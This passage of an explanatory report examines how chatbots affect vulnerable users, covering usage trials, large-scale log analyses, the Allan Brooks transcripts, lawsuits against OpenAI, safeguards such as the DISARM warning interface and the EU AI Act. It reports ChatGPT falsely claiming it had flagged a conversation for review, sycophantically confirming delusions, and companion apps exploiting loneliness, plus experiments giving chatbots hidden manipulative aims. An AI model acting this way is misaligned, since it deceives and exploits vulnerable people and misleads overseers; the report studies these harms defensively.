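Most participants resisted replies they considered deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some of them because they were comforting, convenient or entertaining. Some participants blamed the company and its developers for the replies, while others blamed the model or the user. People who blame themselves for staying too long are unlikely to complain to the company, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that an app does not pressure users to stay.

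## What happens to vulnerable people in real use

The persuasion experiments mostly left out vulnerable people, but they use chatbots every day. Evidence about them comes from a randomised trial, automated analyses of millions of conversations, and individual cases that reached the press or the courts. A trial can show whether chatbot use causes an effect, but mostly in ordinary volunteers. Conversation logs show how often something happens and a full transcript shows how, but neither can easily show what would have happened without the chatbot.

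### A month of daily use

In March 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab reported a trial in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use with harmful consequences.

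On average, people in the trial finished the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show that ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The trial is better at comparing versions of the chatbot. Among people who used it for the same amount of time, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those who typed. This is evidence against the idea that a more human chatbot makes people more dependent. But people talked to the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and typed for 4.4, so comparing people with equal use leaves out any harm a voice does by keeping them talking. The advantages of voice also shrank with longer use. Among heavy users, those with the neutral voice socialised less and had more problematic use than those who typed.

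People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end of the study. The researchers did not assign anyone to long or short use, so this is a correlation.

Fang and colleagues also looked for traits linked to worse results. People with a stronger tendency to become attached to others, and people who avoided their own emotions, were more likely to end up lonely. Dependence was higher among those who had used companion apps before, trusted the chatbot more or saw it as a friend. The researchers treat these links as ideas for future trials, because they examined many traits without controlling any.

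The trial provides little evidence about extreme use. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes of use a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under half an hour. Of the 2,539 people recruited, 61% did not complete the study, and those who left may have differed from those who stayed.

### Evidence of benefit

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least for a short time. Before he led the audit of farewells, Julian De Freitas and his colleagues found in experiments that talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Fang and colleagues cite several studies with similar results, and one that suggests companion chatbots may help prevent suicide. In that study, Bethanie Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and about 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These answers are self-reports with no comparison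 group, as are many of the accounts of harm.

The evidence for purpose-built therapy chatbots is stronger. In 2025 Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College published a trial of Therabot with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. Half could use the chatbot for four weeks, while the others joined a waiting list. Symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% in the chatbot group, clearly more than in the waiting-list group.

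A waiting list is an easy comparison to beat, since people on it know they are getting no treatment. Therabot's developers built it for treatment, and staff monitored its conversations for safety. The trial shows that conversation with a language model can help people who are unwell, but not that a general assistant or a companion app will do the same.

### Heavy users and the direction of cause

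In the second OpenAI and MIT study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues ran automatic classifiers on more than three million conversations from ordinary use to find emotional cues, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. They also surveyed 4,076 users. A minority considered ChatGPT a friend, and the classifiers found more emotional cues in their conversations.

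Most of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The cues that the classifiers detect appeared regularly among the top tenth of users, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. Most users' behaviour changed little during the study, though one small group showed more cues over time and another showed fewer. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives caused these changes.

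People in distress have good reasons to turn to a chatbot. It is available at three in the morning, when friends are asleep, and costs much less than a therapist. They may also find it easier to type a shameful thought than to say it to someone they know. In the trial, people who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues in their conversations.

Correlations between heavy use and distress are hard to interpret because people who are already distressed may be more likely to become heavy users. Suppose that 100 people in a group of 1,000 are lonely, and that 20% of the lonely people become heavy users, compared with 10% of the others. The heavy users will then be 20 lonely people and 90 others, so 18% of them are lonely, compared with 9% of the light users, even though the chatbot in this example has had no effect on anyone. In reality, loneliness may lead to heavy use and heavy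 use may also deepen loneliness, and an observational study would struggle to separate the two effects.

### What the 0.15% figure counts

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, a figure that has been widely repeated. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people.

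The figure does not measure deaths, attempts, or how many people ChatGPT made worse. It counts someone who opened the app because they were already in crisis the same as someone whose distress grew during the conversation.

OpenAI also estimates on the same page that 0.15% of users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to more than one of these groups, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

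All three estimates depend on software that looks for something rare, and OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms. If 1,000 people in a million were in this kind of crisis, a detector that found 900 of them and wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else would also flag about 600 people who were not in crisis. The estimate would be 0.15%, but four in ten of the people flagged would be false alarms. The software could also miss people who hide their intentions, which would make the estimate too low. Georgetown Law (2025) criticised OpenAI for not describing in detail how it identified these conversations, so outsiders can't judge which error is larger.

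### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on what a chatbot does in such conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions don't match their values.

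A transcript seldom shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model removed conversations where disempowerment hardly arose as an issue, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. For distorted beliefs, "mild" includes leaving a minor factual error uncorrected, and "severe" includes confirming a delusion.

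| Type of potential | What happens in severe cases | Frequency of severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Distorted value judgements | The user relies on Claude to decide what is right or wrong | 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many personal decisions | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about 1 in 300 conversations. The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had the potential to disempower them. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% of those about software.

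The model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. This is a lenient test, because on a four-level scale two people choosing at random would be that close 62.5% of the time. The rates are therefore better treated as rough estimates than as exact counts.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, a user seemed to have adopted a false belief and, in many cases, acted on it, for instance by ending a relationship. In another 0.018%, a user regretted doing something, often sending a message that Claude had drafted. Both figures are probably too low, because many people who regret a message never tell the chatbot.

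Claude seldom invented the false beliefs. Usually the user proposed an idea, Claude agreed emphatically, and the user built on it. Anthropic says in its summary of the study that users are "not being passively manipulated", because they ask for these answers and seldom push back. This fairly describes many of the conversations, but a user who asks for reassurance can still be manipulated. Someone who is paranoid may ask whether a neighbour is spying on them, and a chatbot that says yes weakens their ability to reason about it, even though they raised the subject.

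In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values or judgement, but stayed high when users had adopted a false belief and acted on it. A developer who rewarded thumbs up would therefore also reward some of the worst conversations.

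Potentially disempowering conversations also became more common among rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic can't say why, but a change in who gives feedback could explain it.

When a company studies its own product, it chooses the questions, and outsiders can't read the conversations. *Enabling independent research* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot that let three outside groups choose some of the questions. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations but saw only aggregate results. In early findings from the University of Oxford group, users tended to be more positive when Claude was warm. This could be because warmth cheers people up or because cheerful people get warmer replies.

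### Allan Brooks's transcripts

Allan Brooks, a 48-year-old Canadian, spent nearly a month in 2025 believing that the fate of the world depended on him. ChatGPT had told him he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and urged him to warn government agencies. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later got Brooks's permission to read the conversations, which run to more than a million words.

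*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) recounts that Brooks eventually realised what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report it to OpenAI. ChatGPT falsely replied that it had flagged the conversation for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot do this. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team about the severe psychological effect on him. The team's first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

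Adler also ran some of the classifiers from the OpenAI and MIT research on a sample of 200 messages. According to Futurism, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90% as affirming that Brooks was unique. The results show that OpenAI had helped build tools that could have detected the pattern. Because Adler applied them afterwards, the results don't show that OpenAI received warnings at the time and ignored them.

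Brooks's case is clearly one of sycophancy. The transcripts are strong evidence of what ChatGPT wrote but weaker evidence of why he became deluded, since most people who receive flattering replies do not. They also don't show that ChatGPT identified him as vulnerable and treated him differently from other users. OpenAI had already withdrawn its most sycophantic GPT-4o update when Brooks's crisis came in May, so the withdrawal had not solved the problem.

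### What the lawsuits allege

Brooks sued OpenAI in November 2025, and his complaint goes further than Adler's analysis. According to Fortune, he alleges that ChatGPT preyed on his vulnerabilities and manipulated him into delusions, although he had no history of mental illness.

His case is now part of the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a group of similar cases that a San Francisco judge brought together in February 2026. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 cases, while Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. The judge paused them until a trial judge could take over. Coordination lets one court handle shared evidence and legal questions, but does not indicate whether the claims are true.

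The table gives the latest reported status of some of the main cases. The last column describes what each case would show if the allegations proved correct.

| Case | Allegation | Status | Type of failure alleged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family of Adam Raine | ChatGPT became a teenager's closest confidant and validated everything he said before his suicide | Disputed by OpenAI; unresolved in December 2025 | Sycophancy and failure to respond to distress |
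| Family of Amaurie Lacey | OpenAI cut safety testing short, and a 17-year-old's death was a foreseeable result | In the coordinated proceeding | Failure to respond to distress |
| Allan Brooks | ChatGPT exploited his vulnerabilities and induced delusions | In the coordinated proceeding | Exploitation; the transcripts mainly show sycophancy |
| Estate of Suzanne Adams | ChatGPT reinforced her son's delusions about her before he killed her and himself | In the coordinated proceeding | Sycophancy and failure to notice danger |
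| Estate of her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg | ChatGPT drove him to both deaths | Federal judge allowed it to continue in April 2026 | Sycophancy and failure to notice danger |
| Family of Mathias Habib | Months of philosophical conversations left a healthy 15-year-old without hope before his suicide | Filed in October 2026 | Harmful persuasion |
| Mariah Hill and Garrett Works | ChatGPT used their emotional needs to keep them talking, and they developed psychosis | Filed in October 2026 | Exploitation |

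OpenAI's answer in the Raine case shows why outsiders should be careful with chat excerpts. The company told PolitiFact that the family had quoted selectively, but it gave the court the full transcripts under seal, so the public can't check either side's account.

Adams's estate claimed that ChatGPT should have challenged her son's delusions and directed him to get help (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025). Adams had never used ChatGPT, so the person harmed was not the vulnerable user. OpenAI argued that the son's federal case should wait for her estate's, but the judge disagreed, according to Daily Journal. The ruling concerned only the timing of the two cases.

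The accounts of Habib, Hill and Works come from their lawyers. Tech Justice Law (2026), which filed all three cases, expects them to join the coordinated proceeding. It says that Hill longed to communicate with someone who had died, and that ChatGPT used this longing against her. Habib's case is unusual because his family says that ChatGPT raised the subject unprompted and that he had no earlier mental health problems. If so, there may have been no distress for ChatGPT to detect at first.

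*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes thirteen more complaints against the company from a single week in October, eight of them filed by state attorneys general.

### Why the type of failure matters

Sycophancy, exploitation and failure to notice distress can produce nearly identical transcripts, in which a person says something alarming and the chatbot encourages them. Each problem needs a different remedy.

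If the cause is sycophancy, the developer needs to train the model to disagree. This could help everyone, including people whose vulnerability the system never detects. It would probably have helped Brooks more than a better distress detector, because a man who believes he is saving the world may sound excited rather than upset.

If the model failed to notice distress, it needs to recognise danger sooner and direct the person to help. OpenAI acknowledged this kind of failure in *Helping people when they need it most*, saying it had failed to block some harmful content, usually because its classifier underestimated how serious the content was.

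Stopping exploitation requires a change in what the company rewards. Better detection could make exploitation worse by making vulnerable users easier to target. A plaintiff would need more than the chats to prove exploitation. Records of what OpenAI rewarded in training, and comparisons of how the model treated vulnerable and other users, would be much better evidence. OpenAI holds those records, so if the courts order it to hand them over, the lawsuits may reveal more about exploitation than outside researchers have been able to.

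## Safeguards in models and products

A chatbot has to recognise distress before it can help, and the same ability can be used to pick out people to exploit. Making models unable to recognise emotion would prevent both uses. Companies instead try to limit what a model infers and stores, how it replies, and how long a bad conversation goes on before somebody notices.

A question that looks ordinary on its own may be alarming given what the same person wrote last week. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes a model specially trained to supply this context by writing "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs that a user might harm themselves or others. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and says it uses them only for serious safety concerns, not for personalisation. This is a sensible way to protect people, but it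 creates a record of users' worst moments, which would be valuable to anyone trying to sell them something.

A model's inferences about its user also affect whether it refuses a harmful request. When Holmov and colleagues changed what small open-weight models inferred about a user's intentions, their refusals changed even though the request stayed the same. A model that inferred nothing about its users might therefore be less safe as well as less helpful.

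### Inferring and storing less

A company can limit an inference about a user when the model forms it, while the company keeps it, or when someone else asks to use it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) studied what users want at each point. They built a tool that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories, and asked the users to rate 215 of these inferences.

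Most participants were more curious than upset, although 14 of the 18 found at least one inference uncomfortable. One woman was startled that a model could infer from her chats that she might be socially isolated. On a five-point scale, comfort averaged 3.75 when the AI company used an inference to improve later conversations, but 2.58 when advertisers used it. People were especially unwilling to share inferences about their relationships. The sample was small, and people who worry most about privacy probably wouldn't upload their chat history for a study.

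Limiting what a model infers is difficult because the model can detect traits that users don't state. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) gives the example of a model that assumes a user asking about software development is male. A company can at least stop its chatbot from prying. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) recommends that chatbots explain why they need a personal detail, let the user decline, and carry on with less specific information where possible. Auditors could check whether a chatbot keeps probing after someone declines to say more.

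Someone who mentions a bereavement to an AI system has not necessarily consented to it storing a permanent score for the intensity of their grief. *Memory Canonicalization* (2026), which proposes a structured format for AI memories, recommends asking for separate permission to store such scores and letting users correct or delete them without losing the underlying fact. It also warns that scores can look more authoritative than they are. For example, a reviewer might mistake a high score for a clinical sign.

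Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, examined 87 chatbot apps and found nine kinds of privacy control. They described some of these to 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support, and asked how each would affect their willingness to use a chatbot. Being able to delete conversations or an account had the largest positive effect, ahead of opting out of training or running the model on one's own device, which many people found hard to understand.

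Participants often doubted that deletion would also remove what the company had inferred. Their doubt was reasonable, because deleting a conversation does not automatically delete a profile drawn from it. Kwesi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people who had more control over their data disclosed more. A delete button that removes less than users think could therefore leave an exploitative company with more information about them.

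Keeping stored inferences about users' emotions away from the ad system would help limit emotionally targeted advertising. It would do less to control a model trained for engagement, because such a model can learn to recognise vulnerable users from the conversation itself.

### Showing users what the model infers

If users could see what a model infers about them, they could object to it. TalkTuner, a research prototype from 2024, shows users what a chatbot's activations suggest about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, but not their emotions, and lets them change these inferences. Users reported that it made the chatbot more transparent and improved their experience, according to *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026).

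The tool that Monteiro and colleagues built covers more, including personality and relationships, and links each inference to the messages behind it. Participants rated 77% of the inferences as accurate. Some errors came from treating a single request as a habit, or a pasted job description as a fact about the participant. The tool made its own inferences from exported chats, so it shows what a model could infer rather than what ChatGPT had inferred.

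Letting users correct errors in their profiles helps them if the company uses the information well. But a user who changes "stressed" to "recently divorced" also makes their profile more useful to advertisers.

Karny and colleagues built a display that shows the state of the model instead of its picture of the user. It tracks six traits, including empathy, sycophancy and romantic behaviour. For each trait, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer questions under opposite instructions, such as to be sycophantic or to be honest. The difference between the average activations gave a vector **v** for the trait. They then calculated a score from the activation **a** at the end of each user message:

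**score = (a · v) / ‖v‖²**

The score measures how far the activation extends along the trait's direction and is available before the model writes its reply. If the romantic score jumps when a user mentions feeling lonely, the display highlights the jump.

In a trial, 246 people each had two ten-minute conversations with a chatbot. In the first, they saw no scores, and they judged the chatbot's traits less accurately afterwards than before. In the second, some again saw no scores, while others saw a fixed display or one that updated after every message. Either display reduced people's errors by about a third of a standard deviation, and the updating one did better than the fixed one.

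The trial measured errors against the same internal scores that the displays were based on, so some of the improvement may come from remembering the display rather than understanding the chatbot. The scores may also be least useful where users most need them. In simulated conversations with an ordinary assistant, messages designed to make it more empathetic raised the empathy score by 0.66, but messages designed to make it sycophantic raised that score by only 0.06.

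### Rules and training for the reply

Developers also write down how a model should treat people and train it accordingly. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026 for its general-access Claude models, mostly explains the reasons for good behaviour instead of listing fixed rules. It allows Claude to appeal to someone's emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and forbids exploiting psychological weaknesses. Operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, may restrict what it does but may not turn it against their users.

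Anthropic decided against some simple rules, such as always recommending professional help. According to the Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series*, the company worried that such a rule would train Claude to put following rules ahead of helping people. This is a reasonable concern, since someone who has had a bad day may only want to talk. But outsiders can check whether a model follows a fixed rule much more easily than they can check its judgement.

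A constitution describes how a developer wants a model to behave, but the model may behave differently. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, still broke some of the EUDAIMONIA benchmark's rules when given difficult prompts. Anthropic also has some specialised models that don't fully fit its constitution.

OpenAI has published more detailed results from training a model to respond to distress. With help from more than 170 clinicians, it wrote guides to good and bad replies in three areas, then trained GPT-5 to follow them. For example, the model should encourage a user who prefers chatbots to people to keep up their human relationships, and should not confirm a delusion. OpenAI reported these results in October 2025:

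| Area | Reduction in poor replies in real use | Reduction compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Automated test score, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

All three measures improved substantially, but the automated scores probably make the new model look better than it was. OpenAI wrote the definitions of a good reply, trained the model to meet them, and tested it against them. The clinicians found smaller improvements, although they compared the new model with GPT-4o rather than the August version of GPT-5. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was acceptable. None of the figures measures whether users were better off afterwards.

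A researcher who tested how several chatbots respond to delusions told 404 Media that Anthropic and OpenAI had worked seriously on the problem, but that some developers had no time for safety research because they were under pressure to release models quickly. Training on good examples may fail if another part of the training still rewards exploitation, as happened in the experiments with simulated users.

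### Watching the whole conversation

A reply that seems harmless by itself may be part of a conversation that is going badly. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its safeguards needed to be stronger in long conversations. In its 2026 tests of difficult cases, training ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a long conversation increased safe responses by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. Where the signs were spread over separate conversations, the increases were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% increase could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

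The safety summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained errors. An error in a summary could make ChatGPT wrongly treat someone as dangerous or suicidal in later conversations. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without the summaries.

These systems look for danger in what the user writes, so they may not detect when the chatbot is causing it. For that, a company needs a classifier for manipulation in the chatbot's replies. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tried to build one in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. Two of the researchers labelled the tactics and hidden incentives in 100 replies and agreed only moderately (kappa 0.35 to 0.49). A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs (kappa 0.01 to 0.11).

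A classifier would have to be very accurate to be useful in long conversations. Suppose it wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent. In a conversation with 30 harmless replies, it would have a 79% chance of raising at least one false alarm, and users would soon learn to ignore it.

Detecting a pattern over many messages may be easier than identifying a tactic in one. When Adler later ran OpenAI's classifiers on Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT, they detected weeks of nearly constant agreement. A company could use a pattern like that to trigger a review without deciding whether any particular sentence was manipulative.

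### DISARM: warnings during a conversation

Since their classifier didn't work, Smith and colleagues tested what warnings could do if detection were close to perfect. They gave a chatbot based on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite a harmful hidden aim, such as steering someone who asked about money towards risky decisions. Before each reply, it had to plan which manipulative tactic and hidden incentive to use, if any. An interface called DISARM then revealed this plan to the user in four ways:

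1. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns that it could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply.
2. A small tag under each manipulative reply identifies the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social.
3. If the user clicks on the reply, the interface highlights the relevant words, names the tactic, and explains how it may work and what hidden aim it may serve.
4. A summary, laid out like a nutrition label, shows how many replies used manipulation and which tactics they used.

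An earlier version kept a detailed panel open beside the chat. People in a pilot study found it overwhelming and rarely used it, so the researchers replaced it with the summary, which users open when they want it.

In the main experiment, 488 American adults asked the chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about, and 238 of them had DISARM. Everyone rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after sending seven to ten messages. Ratings moved an average of 15.3 points towards the chatbot's aim without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a reduction of 78%.

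People with DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less (3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0) and considered its advice more biased. DISARM had a smaller effect on whether they planned to follow the advice. A warning can evidently protect people who don't argue back, since only 4.6% of their messages challenged the chatbot's motives, and in about 40% they carried on without resisting.

The DISARM experiment is the best evidence so far that a warning during a conversation can reduce manipulation. In the earlier experiment with a chatbot that sensed people's heart rates, telling participants about the sensing did not clearly reduce its effect on their attitudes. DISARM may have worked better because it pointed to particular words and explained the motive behind them, but its features were all tested together, so it is unclear which ones mattered. Some participants may also have been swayed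 less because the warnings made it obvious what the researchers hoped to find.

A larger limitation is that every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether DISARM would make people reject honest advice, or what effect false alarms would have. Research on conflicts of interest has found that disclosure can backfire, for instance by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust. Smith and colleagues also worry that a warning system could make people feel safe to keep talking to a manipulative chatbot, when the safest choice may be to leave.

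### Breaks, age checks and human help

The simplest safeguards interrupt the conversation or bring in another person. ChatGPT reminds people to take breaks during long sessions, and OpenAI has expanded its referrals to crisis hotlines. It also moves some sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI's published results don't separate the effect of the reminders from the effect of model training. A reminder is easy to dismiss, particularly for someone who has nobody else to talk to.

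Age checks let a company protect children without detecting how each one feels. In November 2025 Character.ai stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended chats with its characters. Such a rule works only as well as the age check, and estimating age from someone's behaviour requires another inference about them.

Referral to human help works only if the chatbot is honest about what it can do and somebody competent responds. In Brooks's case, ChatGPT falsely told him that it had reported his conversation, and OpenAI's support team sent him generic replies. Adler describes another distressed user, who died in April 2025 and had believed he was messaging OpenAI's executives through ChatGPT. Adler recommends giving chatbots an up-to-date list of their features and regularly testing whether they describe these truthfully. He also wants companies to staff support teams properly, though he acknowledges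 that OpenAI receives an enormous number of questions.

Extra steps can put people off when they most need help. In the study by Kwesi and colleagues, people recognised that a second login check would protect their conversations, but they were less willing to use a chatbot that required one because it would get in the way when they were upset. A long age check or a form to fill in before reaching a counsellor could have the same effect.

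### Manipulation as a severe risk

AI companies also publish frameworks for the most serious dangers of new models, and they disagree about whether to include manipulation. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, these levels mark the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes further precautions. Google DeepMind kept the manipulation level in the version it published in April 2026.

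Google DeepMind has a level it calls "exploratory" for models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025).

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* lists manipulation under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Its definition fits a fraudster or propagandist better than an ordinary company that wants more of its users' time. A companion app that keeps users a minute longer each time they say goodbye would probably fall far below its threshold, even if it did this to millions of people.

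OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the categories tracked in its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. It said that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It said it would instead address persuasion through its rules for models and users and by investigating misuse. Removing it is defensible for political persuasion, where the measured effects of a single conversation are modest, but emotional exploitation can seriously harm one person without affecting society as a whole.

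Six months later, OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a new model. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* lists emotional reliance beside categories such as harassment and extremism. The test covers how a model replies to a user who has become emotionally attached to it, while Google DeepMind's threshold concerns how much influence a model could have if someone set out to misuse it. A model could do well on OpenAI's test and still be very good at manipulating people when an operator told it to.

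### When the operator exploits the user

Most of these safeguards depend on the company running the chatbot wanting to protect its users. A company that wants to exploit them can leave out the dashboard, ignore the warning signs, or use those signs to choose targets. It could also show users a harmless profile while using a more detailed one itself.

If the operator rents its model from another company, that company's training and monitoring still offer some protection. The rule in Claude's constitution matters most here because the operator can't edit it. Anthropic also wants its more specific guidelines never to conflict with the constitution. But such a rule protects users only if the model follows it under pressure and recognises what the operator is doing. Smith and colleagues got Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to pursue a harmful hidden aim using only instructions, and GPT-4o had done the same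 in earlier experiments.

An operator can also hide its purpose from the model. Suppose one program identifies lonely users and another asks a rented model to write a friendly message about a subscription. The model receives an ordinary marketing request and has no reason to refuse. The model's developer could notice the scheme only by connecting the message to how the operator chose its recipients, and that information stays on the operator's computers.

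An operator that runs an open-weight model has even fewer limits, because it can retrain the model to remove behaviour it doesn't want. Users' remaining defences are to tell the chatbot less, stop using it, or run an independent checker on their own device. The operator couldn't control the checker, but the checker could analyse only the text. DISARM depended on the manipulative chatbot revealing its plan, which an exploitative company would not allow, and the classifier meant to work without the plan failed.

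Even a much better classifier would not have access to the operator's instructions, its targeting data or the metrics it used to choose between product versions. An operator that is exploiting its users is unlikely to hand these over unless someone can compel it to.

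## What the law forbids and what it leaves open

Public authorities can compel a company to hand over records that users and researchers never see. In the European Union, the national authorities that enforce product rules can demand documents and data about an AI system. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can issue subpoenas. But an authority needs a law the company may have broken, and few laws deal directly with using a person's emotions against them.

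Suppose a companion app detects loneliness in what people type and uses it to sell an upgrade. When a healthy 45-year-old man writes on a Saturday night that nobody has called all week, the app's character replies that it gets lonely too, and that for €10 a month they could talk for as long as he likes. The EU's AI Act explicitly bans some kinds of manipulation by AI but probably doesn't forbid this, although older European consumer law might.

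### The ban on manipulative techniques

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its list of banned practices has applied since February 2025. A company that breaks one of these bans faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published that February, advise authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because breaking them carries the highest fines. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

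Article 5(1)(a) bans harmful manipulation. Four conditions must all hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
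4. The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The character's appeal could well count as a manipulative technique. The ban covers pressure that people notice but cannot resist, as well as hidden influence, and it can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. The European Commission includes systems that learn manipulative tactics because those tactics earn good ratings, as happened in the training experiments with simulated users. The ban may not apply if the behaviour was incidental and the company had taken suitable steps to prevent harm.

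It is less clear whether the law forbids a neutrally worded offer timed for a lonely evening. The Commission calls it manipulation when a hidden system infers shoppers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products at the moment they are most likely to buy. The app's method is similar, but the Commission's example involves higher prices and an emotion recognition system, which the Act defines as one that uses biometric data such as faces or voices.

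An authority would need to show that the technique is likely to impair the decision of an average person in the targeted group. If the manipulation is highly personalised, the authority can consider a particular individual instead. It would not have to prove that the man would have refused the upgrade on any other night.

The case would probably fail because the harm to the man is too small. The upgrade costs him €120 a year. If 100,000 lonely users bought it, the company would earn €12 million a year, but no user would lose more than €120 of that. The Commission says that the number of people affected matters, but also that the effect on each person must be significant. A practice that takes a little from many people can therefore be very profitable without reaching the harm threshold.

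Psychological harm could be serious enough for the ban to apply. The Commission gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent, potentially leading to suicidal behaviour. In another of its examples, the ban would not apply because the app uses affective computing to make users more engaged but is unlikely to cause unhealthy attachment or other serious harm. Most real apps probably lie between these two examples, and the Commission acknowledges that psychological harm builds up over time and is difficult to measure.

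The Act does not hold a company responsible for harm it could not reasonably foresee, such as depression caused by events in a user's life that it knew nothing about. A company whose app had flagged the user as lonely would find this defence harder to use.

### Loneliness and the protected groups

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation". An authority does not have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision, because the law presumes that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves. The authority still has to show that the system materially distorted behaviour and was likely to cause significant harm.

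The man in the example belongs to none of these groups. The European Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it. Grief would presumably be excluded for the same reason, so an app that exploited the man's grief after his mother died probably would not break this ban. A passing state can count if it is economic, such as temporary unemployment or heavy debt, so an app that exploited his worries after he lost his job might break it. The Commission adds that exploiting loneliness may still break Article 5(1)(a).

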